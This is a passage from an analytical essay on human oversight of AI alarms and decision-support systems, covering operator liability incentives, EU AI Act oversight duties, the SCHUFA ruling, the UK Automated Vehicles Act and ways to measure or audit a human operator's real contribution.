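In a survey of breast-imaging specialists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a European survey, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility when AI caused harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Some hospitals store the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer could easily find a flag that the radiologist had dismissed. Grayson Baird, who worked on the mock-juror experiments, describes the danger in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird thinks this risk leads radiologists to agree with the AI too often, causing extra tests and anxiety for patients and higher costs for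 everyone.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, provide a model of this incentive. Suppose that a needless response to an alarm costs 1 and a missed event costs 10. If p is the probability that the event is real, ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of 10p and responding has an expected cost of 1 − p. The two are equal when:

p = 1 / (1 + 10) = 9.1%

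The operator should respond if the probability is higher than that. Now suppose that the employer also punishes anyone who ignores a true alarm, and that the operator minds this as much as a cost of 15. A miss then costs the operator 25 in all, and the threshold falls:

p = 1 / (1 + 10 + 15) = 3.8%

An alarm that is right 5% of the time falls between these thresholds. An operator with no other information should ignore it, but the penalty makes it rational to obey it every time.

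The operator may also be able to examine the case. The last two rows of this table assume an examination with a d′ of 1 that is independent of the alarm. The total cost leaves out the penalty itself.

| Per 100 alarms, five of them true | Needless responses | Missed events | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator ignores every alarm | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Operator obeys every alarm | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Operator examines each case, no penalty | 12 | 2.8 | 40 |
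| Operator examines each case, fears the penalty | 39 | 1.1 | 50 |

The penalty nearly doubles the cost for an operator with no information beyond the alarm, from 50 to 95. For an operator who examines each case, the penalty prevents fewer than two misses but adds 27 needless responses. This raises the total cost to 50, which is no better than ignoring every alarm.

Blame for responding needlessly when the alarm is silent also pushes operators towards agreeing with the machine. Suppose an employer punishes such responses, and the operator minds the punishment as much as a cost of 5. The operator will then act during a silence only if the probability of a real event exceeds 37.5%, instead of 9.1%. The dairy's raters would have created a different mix of incentives, because some of them blamed the operator for obeying as well as for checking.

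McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that operators may behave this way even if nobody punishes them. People often feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and an operator may treat the machine's recommendation as the default, so a mistake made by departing from it hurts more. McLaughlin and Spiess's model is theoretical, but they cite a 2023 study by Albright that found recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions.

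#### When a penalty helps

The example assumes that the operator already cares about a miss as much as everyone else does, but some operators don't. If a nurse gives the walk to a patient's bed a weight of 1 and a missed case a weight of only 2, the nurse will respond only when the probability is above a third. Adding a penalty of 8 for a miss would bring the threshold back to 9.1%, while adding 15 would lower it to 5.6%, which is too low. To choose the right penalty, an employer would need to know how much its staff already care about misses. A jury that awards damages years later is not trying to choose the penalty that would produce the right threshold.

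A penalty can also be pointless. The dairy's alerts were so reliable that an operator who relied only on memory would have to fear blame worth more than 300,000 shekels before it made sense to check a suspicious one. Blaming the operator for following an alert would either change nothing or lead to many needless trips up the ladder to check.

#### Changing the alarm or the rule

McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing how the machine gives advice. If operators are afraid to overrule a warning, the designer can set the machine to warn less often. In the simplest case, where operators obey every alarm and have no information of their own, the alarm should sound only when the probability of a real event is above 9.1%.

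They also suggest that the machine should sometimes give no recommendation, so that the person can decide without worrying about contradicting it. Wang and colleagues proposed something similar for uncertain knee scans. An alarm would need a third signal for this, because silence already suggests that nothing is wrong.

More simply, an employer could punish operators for failing to check an alarm but not for reaching the wrong conclusion after a proper check. A nurse who examined the patient and had good reason to dismiss the alarm would then have no extra penalty to fear. The employer would have to give nurses enough time for the checks, or the new rule would be as unfair as the old one.

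### When liability reaches the maker

Operators can also face liability for following a machine. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) studies a 2024 US rule under which healthcare providers that receive federal funds may not discriminate against patients through clinical algorithms. When the government proposed the rule, it said providers would not be liable for algorithms they had not developed, but might be liable for decisions based on them.

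In the model, a company sells an AI program for two groups of patients. Improving its accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group, for example because there is less data about them. A doctor decides whether to consult the program and whether to follow its advice. If the program is less accurate for the disadvantaged group and the doctor follows its wrong advice about a patient in that group, the doctor pays a penalty.

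A small penalty makes the doctor consult the program less often for disadvantaged patients, even when it would help them. As the penalty grows, the company has more reason to improve the program for that group, and eventually makes it equally accurate for both. The doctor then has less to fear and uses it more. Luan and colleagues find that requiring equal accuracy by law can hurt both groups. The company may make the program much less accurate for the advantaged group and only slightly more accurate for the other.

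These results assume the doctor knows how accurate the program is for each group. Real doctors may often be guessing, as early users of the Epic Sepsis Model were. The analysis also deliberately leaves out malpractice law, under which the same doctor might be liable for ignoring correct advice. Enforcement is uncertain too, because a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about rules or practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. If that keeps the expected penalty small, the rule may discourage doctors from using AI but give its makers too little reason to improve it.

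In this model, liability puts pressure on the maker because doctors can stop consulting its program, which loses the company business. That wouldn't work for most alarms, because a nurse can't choose not to hear them. Punishing nurses therefore puts little pressure on the alarm's maker. The hospital chose the alarm and can replace it, which is a reason to make the hospital pay instead.

### A ceiling on contractual penalties

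A company that sells expert work done with AI, such as reading medical scans, may assure clients that a capable person checks the results, but clients can't easily tell whether that person could catch a mistake. Bauer published a model in September 2026 in which the company proves its sincerity by promising to pay a multiple of the client's loss if the work fails. The company pays this penalty, not the employee who checks the work. A company without capable staff would fail more often and so find the promise too expensive.

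The client can collect only if it can prove the failure, so the promise has to be larger than the loss:

smallest sufficient multiple = 1 / (share of failures that the client can prove)

Bauer assumes that a client could prove 78% of failures in reading scans remotely. If the company and whoever checks its work rely on the same underlying AI model, they will miss some of the same mistakes. If these shared misses cut the share of failures the client could prove by two-fifths, to about 47%, the company would have to promise about 2.1 times the loss.

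Courts don't enforce every such promise. Since a decision of the UK Supreme Court in 2015, English courts have rejected a contractual penalty if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party that receives it. Bauer asks whether courts will recognise an interest in keeping people who can catch AI's mistakes, and makes four main assumptions:

- Companies promise the largest multiple that the law could allow.
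- A court that recognises the interest enforces the promise in full, and otherwise it awards only ordinary compensation.
- The court recognises the interest only if the multiple that companies and clients expect courts to enforce would be large enough to distinguish capable companies from the rest.
- Cases differ in how easily clients can prove a failure and in how far the company and its checker share the same AI model.

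Under these assumptions, the law depends on what people expect it to be. For England, Bauer sets the highest multiple of the loss that courts will enforce at four. If people expect a multiple below about 1.77, too few promises work, courts see little to protect, and the expected multiple falls to one, while above 1.77 it rises to four. In the United States, the multiple stays at one because courts compare agreed damages with the actual or expected loss and not with a wider interest.

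In the model, a temporary loss of insurance can also have lasting effects. Some insurers excluded generative AI from their cover in January 2026, which leaves companies with less money to keep their promises. If the amount they could pay fell to 1.5 times the loss for three model periods, the expected multiple would drop below 1.77 and keep falling to one, even after the insurance returned. The multiple would recover if the cover returned after one period, and a clear ruling from an appeal court could also restore it.

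The third assumption is the least convincing. A client who pays for a capable human check has an obvious interest in getting one, whatever promises other companies make. If courts recognised that interest, the expected multiple in England would always rise to four, and there would be no lasting trap. Bauer knows of no court that has done so. The figure of four comes from an English case about the interest rate on an overdue debt, and Bauer chose the model's other values without estimating them from court decisions about AI. A computer has checked part of the mathematics, but this doesn't test whether judges would behave as the model requires. Bauer runs a compliance firm and discloses this.

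Even if courts enforced large penalties, the effect on operators would depend on how companies responded. A company that owed four times the loss whenever its staff missed a mistake might give them more time for each case, or it might discipline anyone who wrongly overruled the AI. In the second case, staff would have the same reason to follow the AI as the operator facing a penalty of 15, and clients would be paying extra for an independent check that staff were afraid to make.

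## What oversight rules require, and where a measure could enter them

An operator who is afraid to overrule a machine can't oversee it properly. From December 2027, European law will require many organisations to give somebody the authority and training to oversee the machine. Data-protection law already treats a decision differently if a person played a real part in it, and a British law on self-driving cars excuses the person in the driving seat from some offences. None of these laws specifies how to measure a person's contribution. A score such as ResQu might help, but only for some purposes, and people could manipulate it.

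### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the maker and the deploying organisation. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, the maker must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
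- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the maker and the authorities and stop using the system.

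The overseer need not be the operator who receives the alarm. A hospital that forbids nurses to override a sepsis alert might comply by naming as overseer a doctor who is available when the alert sounds. There are good reasons to involve more people than the operator. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, concludes that overseeing decision-support systems is too big a task for the judges who review each output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, recommend at least three layers of oversight, in which one person corrects individual outputs, another looks for patterns across many cases, and a third enforces the rules. A nurse can reject a false sepsis alarm, but it would take someone with the combined records to discover that the alarm misses very old patients.

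Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can waive this for police and border authorities. Such a rule would have barred a Rite Aid employee from confronting a shopper because of a phone alert alone. But two employees who compare the same blurred photograph with the same shopper will often make the same mistake, so the second check catches fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were unrelated.

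These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gives the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as reasons. The new dates, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which is 16 months later than planned. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.
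- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery. This is a delay of one year.

A sepsis alarm would probably count as a medical device and so fall under the later date. The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component", which helps determine whether some systems are high-risk. A component now qualifies only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Most alarms have that purpose, but makers of borderline products now have a reason to describe them as "user assistance" instead.

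The harder problem is checking whether anyone complies. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that it is difficult to set standards for when oversight is "effective", or for when an overseer has recognised automation bias. Bauer, whose model of contractual penalties starts from the same difficulty, notes that a regulator can see whether a company assigned and trained an overseer, but that this is a poor guide to whether that person can override the system. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, which Bauer cites, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't actually overturn its output.

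### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation allows a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if the person explicitly consents, a specific law allows it, or a contract makes it necessary. Douer and Meyer pointed out that an institution can appear to comply by adding an employee who approves everything.

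In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the lender made a decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) attributes the ruling to the fact that the person at the lender considered no other data about the applicant's creditworthiness.

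The judgment matters for alarms because the court looked past the person who formally decides. If a hospital requires nurses to start treatment whenever an alarm sounds, then by the same reasoning the alarm arguably makes the decision. A court would still have to find that the effect on the patient was significant enough and that none of the exceptions applied.

Whether a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score is partly a factual question, and ResQu could help answer it. A lender who approves everyone above a certain credit score and rejects everyone below it has a ResQu score of 0. But a careful lender who reads each applicant's bank records and usually reaches the same conclusion as the agency will also have a low ResQu score. Researchers could distinguish the two by showing loan officers copies of the same application with different credit scores and counting how often the decision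 changed.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility without measuring how much a person contributed. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. The company responsible for the vehicle's authorisation is accountable to the regulator for how the car drives. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

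The protection is mainly against criminal liability. Victims get compensation under a 2018 Act. The car's insurer pays for an accident the car caused while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the maker. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

Under the British rule, a car qualifies only if it can drive safely without a person watching the road. Tesla's Autopilot in the Key Largo crash would not have qualified, because George McGee was supposed to be watching. The rule is simple to apply because responsibility depends on whether the feature was on, which the car can record, and the person has no driving to do while it is on. Most alarms don't fit this pattern, because they exist to make a person do something. The closest case is the dairy operator whose best policy was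 always to obey an alert.

The hard cases will come when the car signals the user-in-charge to take over. The car must give enough warning, and the user's immunity ends when the warning period does. If that period is too short for someone who has been reading or resting, the user could become a moral crumple zone, because the law would shift blame back to them just as the situation becomes difficult.

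### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of government technology, reviewed 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make flawed algorithms look safe and let agencies and software companies avoid accountability by blaming the official who was supposed to catch mistakes.

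Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the plan before the agency could go ahead.

The claim about people's abilities is too broad if it covers every kind of oversight. Child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania were less likely to follow wrong risk scores, and clinicians reading knee scans corrected two-thirds of an AI's mistakes. These examples don't refute Green's proposal, which is to check whether oversight works in a particular place. A hospital can't assume that tired nurses will do as well as clinicians in a quiet laboratory. The stronger objection is that waiting for evidence can do harm. In Sweden, screening with AI found more breast cancers than ordinary screening, and blocking it until there was proof that radiologists catch its mistakes might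 have led to deaths. A limited trial with close monitoring would be a reasonable compromise, and it would produce the evidence Green wants.

In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor shares the concern about legitimising defective systems. It draws on work by Sterz and colleagues to list four conditions for effective oversight. The operator needs a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the system's decisions, the agency to override them, and intentions that fit the role.

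Two of its examples show how an organisation can undermine these conditions while keeping a person in the process. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. The rules allowed advisers to change the category, but advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared people's tax records with the income they had reported and produced demands for repayment. Employees were supposed to review the demands, but their targets rewarded them for issuing more.

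An employer can shape its staff's intentions, so the condition about intentions does not necessarily put the blame back on individual operators. The EDPS describes a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI system than from a biased one. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had told them to.

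The EDPS also recommends a "presumption of automation". If operators rely heavily on a system's advice, the organisation should manage the system as though it acted alone. This guidance is about precautions and does not change who has to prove what in court.

### A formal classification of human involvement

Chiodo and colleagues think the law should distinguish more carefully between kinds of human involvement. They borrow the term "oracle machine" from the theory of computation, where it means a program that can pause and ask an outside source, the oracle, a question. Here the oracle is a person. A question is "real" only if different answers could lead to different outputs.

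| Type | Real questions | Example: planning a car journey | Mathematical equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, but the person can stop the process | The program gives one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it | Total function: the program fixes the output by itself |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The program offers several routes, and the driver chooses | Many-one reduction: the person's one answer is the output |
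| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | The program and the driver discuss where, when and how to travel | Turing reduction: the program can keep asking and use each answer |

They argue that the law should require at least endpoint action in high-stakes settings, and preferably involved interaction, because a person who takes part earlier can correct more. But involved interaction also makes it harder to work out afterwards who caused a mistake, since the person's answers and the machine's outputs affect each other at every step.

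The classification doesn't count stopping the machine as an output, which is awkward for alarms and weapons. A person who can veto every attack by an autonomous weapon counts as doing only trivial monitoring, although a veto could save lives. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the power to stop a machine can be crucial for safety. Under ResQu, the person with the veto would get credit for vetoes that the classifier's output didn't predict.

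The classification also describes what a person could do, while ResQu measures what the person does or would do. A nurse who may accept or reject each alarm is classified as having endpoint action, even if the nurse has never rejected one. Chiodo and colleagues do consider behaviour when they reclassify the lender in the SCHUFA case as trivial monitoring, because the lender looked only at the score. They accept that checking which type an arrangement is in practice is a separate and difficult problem. A regulator could sensibly use the classification to examine a system's design and a measure to examine how people use the system.

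### Four possible uses of a responsibility measure

Douer and Meyer proposed some uses for ResQu themselves. Others follow by reasoning from existing law.

| Use | Data needed | Who holds the data | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design test before deployment | Expected sensitivity (d′) and thresholds of the classifier and operator, and the base rate | The maker and the organisation that will install the system | Douer and Meyer propose it; the link to Article 14 is an inference |
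| Reported figure during use | Numbers of alarms and silences, and what operators did after each | The deploying organisation | Douer and Meyer suggest it as internal feedback; reporting it to a regulator is an inference |
| Trigger that moves the burden of proof | The same numbers for the period before an accident, or an estimate from the design | The deploying organisation and the maker | Inference |
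| Expert evidence on dividing fault | Error rates, what the operator could see, and the costs of each outcome | The maker, the deploying organisation and the operator | Douer and Meyer hope the score could affect legal treatment; using it for percentages is an inference |

#### A design test

Article 14 requires the maker to identify oversight measures before selling a system, so the maker could estimate the operator's score at the same time. If the score were near 0, the maker would have to explain what the operator was there to do, and buyers would have reason not to treat that person as a safeguard. The design might still be good, because an excellent classifier leaves little for anyone to add.

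The maker could get a better score by assuming a better operator. In Douer and Meyer's weapon example, fatigue cut the operator's score from about 55% to about 20%, and a maker would naturally report the higher figure. A regulator could ask for both figures, with evidence from staff at the end of a night shift.

An estimate made in good faith can still miss a fatal weakness in the design. Chiodo and colleagues describe the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris in April 2019. The alarm system sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without the exact location. The employee on duty, who was on his third day in the job, phoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed before the guard reached the right one and somebody called the fire brigade. The guard had independent information, which ResQu scores highly, but the model leaves out time. A design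 test would therefore also need a limit on how long a check may take, and limits on the number of alarms like those in industrial standards.

#### A reported figure

Once a system is in use, the calculation needs only the number of times operators acted and did not act when an alarm sounded, and the same two numbers for when none did. A deploying organisation could produce these four numbers from its records, but the logs that Article 26 requires may not be enough. The AI system generates those logs, and a sepsis alarm's log may show that it sounded but not whether anybody started antibiotics. The hospital would have to match the alarms with patients' treatment records, including those of patients who set off no alarm.

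The figure is also easy to manipulate, because random overrides raise it. Take 1,000 intensive-care patients, of whom 200 have sepsis. The alarm sounds for 180 of them and for 40 patients without sepsis. Nurses who treat everyone the alarm flags, and nobody else, score 0. Suppose the hospital then tells them to reject one flag in ten at random:

H(X|Y) / H(X) = 0.103 / 0.718 = 14%

The hospital has raised its score from 0 to 14% by making its care much worse. Four patients have avoided needless treatment, but 18 patients with sepsis have gone untreated.

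Publishing the results of overrides beside the score would expose this. In the example, 18 of 22 overrides were mistakes. But the hospital would then have to find out what happened to each patient. Anyone with that information could calculate the operators' net gain directly and would have less need for ResQu. The EDPS cites a more general proposal by legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations should publish the results of testing their human oversight. The EDPS also calls for standard metrics but doesn't endorse a particular one.

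#### A trigger for the burden of proof

In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the operator was careless. In practice, though, whoever made the last decision has to explain it to an employer, a licensing board or a jury. A new rule could presume that operators were not at fault if the job gave them little room to affect the outcome. The maker or the deploying organisation would then have to show that the system and the working conditions were adequate. Directive 2024/2853 already lets courts presume in some circumstances that a product was defective, but a small human contribution is not one of those circumstances.

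A trigger based on the operator's own past behaviour would reward the wrong people. A nurse who obeyed every alarm without checking the patient would score 0 and gain protection, while a nurse who examined patients and rejected false alarms could lose it. The hospital, by contrast, would want its nurses above the limit and might encourage a few random overrides to keep them there.

A score estimated from the design would avoid this, because nurses and managers couldn't change it through their behaviour on the ward. But the maker and the hospital would supply most of the figures, and both would benefit from overstating what the operator could contribute. If they refused to disclose the data, a court might have to assume the figures most favourable to the operator.

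Basing the presumption on working conditions would be simpler. If a hospital couldn't show that a nurse had time to check the alarm, authority to reject it and accurate information about its error rates, the court would presume the hospital was at fault. The evidence would come from rotas, written rules and training records, which are easier to understand than entropy. A hospital could still fake compliance by writing a generous rule that nobody had time to follow, so the court would need the alarm logs too. Six months is a short time to keep the logs, since families often take longer to sue.

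#### Expert evidence

An expert witness could use Douer and Meyer's measures for single decisions to help a jury understand what an operator reasonably believed, but each side would choose the inputs that suited it. In their worked example, 20% of cases are signals, and dismissing the alarm is fully reasonable, with a score of 1. If the alarm were for sepsis and a family's expert placed the patient in a high-risk group in which 70% had it, the same alarm and observation would give a 45% probability of sepsis, and the score would fall to about 0.08. The nurse's lawyer would argue for a different group. A court could reduce the problem by appointing its own expert, or by making both sides agree on the comparison group before anyone calculates a score.

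Dividing damages by percentage is harder, because ResQu does not separate the maker's part from the hospital's. Chiodo and colleagues suggest looking to British asbestos cases for a more nuanced approach. Workers who breathed asbestos at several firms developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, and nobody could prove which firm's fibres caused it. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords made each negligent employer pay damages in proportion to its share of the exposure. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, so that victims could recover full damages from any one of these employers.

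The method could work for a changed threshold if the records of which patients the change affected no longer existed. When a hospital's higher threshold raises misses in the screening programme from 10 to 27, the change accounts for 63% of the risk to any patient whom the alarm missed. The maker would be liable for the other 37% only if its original design was defective, because even a good detector misses some cases. If the maker was liable but bankrupt, dividing the damages this way would leave the family with 63% of what they were owed, which is why Parliament objected to it for asbestos victims.

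### Simpler tests

Airports test baggage screeners with Threat Image Projection, which inserts realistic images of dangerous items into X-ray scans at unpredictable times. Screeners immediately learn whether they caught or missed the item. Unlike ResQu, the test has a known right answer, and it helps keep screeners alert when real threats are rare. The EDPS recommends it as a model for other kinds of oversight.

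About 100 planted cases are enough to estimate a catch rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points. The employer can cheat by planting obvious items or warning staff in advance, so an outside body should choose the cases. Staff may also learn to recognise planted cases. For operators who receive alarms, the cases should include false alarms as well as threats the alarm missed, because someone who stopped every bag would get a perfect score on a test with only threats.

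The method transfers well to scan reading but less well to ward care. A hospital could send nurses false sepsis alarms, but at five minutes each, 100 of them would take more than eight hours of nursing time away from patients who need it. The hospital also can't give a patient sepsis to test whether nurses notice it without an alarm. A simulation would be safer, but nurses who know it is a simulation may be more careful than usual.

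Audits of overrides use real cases instead. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. Like the override rates for drug alerts, that figure means little unless we also know how accurate the system is. In the intensive-care example, 82% of sepsis alarms are true. If nurses started treatment after 95% of all alarms, at least 13 of every 100 alarms would lead to treatment for a patient without sepsis.

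A good audit would sample the recommendations that operators accepted as well as those they rejected, since accepting a wrong one is also a mistake. If operators also recorded their own opinion before seeing the system's recommendation, as the EDPS suggests when there is time, an auditor could count how often the system corrected them and how often it misled them. Operators can defeat this check by entering a quick guess to reach the next screen, and it doesn't suit an alarm meant to make somebody look in the first place.

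Questionnaires take less work. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tested them in a simulated pandemic, in which participants acted as doctors allocating scarce hospital beds. The AI either advised on each patient, handled the patients the participant assigned to it, or decided about everyone by following instructions the participant had given in advance. Participants felt more engaged and had more control in the first two arrangements, and their decisions followed ethical guidelines more closely. They reported a lighter moral burden when the AI decided about everyone.

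These answers can show that a design makes people feel like bystanders, which an alarm log would not. But Van den Bosch and colleagues distinguish felt control from actual control, so they also compared decisions with guidelines and with participants' own moral values. They consider compliance with guidelines a weak measure too, because a system might comply by coincidence. An employer could improve the answers just by adding a useless option or letting staff know which answers it expected. People may also be sincere but wrong, like the clinicians in the knee study, who all denied in interviews that the AI had misled them.

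For a hospital, the most practical combination is probably an audit of real alarms, an anonymous questionnaire about time and authority, and a few planted cases for staff who read scans. ResQu could help the auditors choose where to look first. If nurses on a ward almost never go against the alarm, either the alarm is very good or the nurses have stopped checking. The auditors would need to visit on an ordinary night, when one nurse is covering thirty patients, to find out which.
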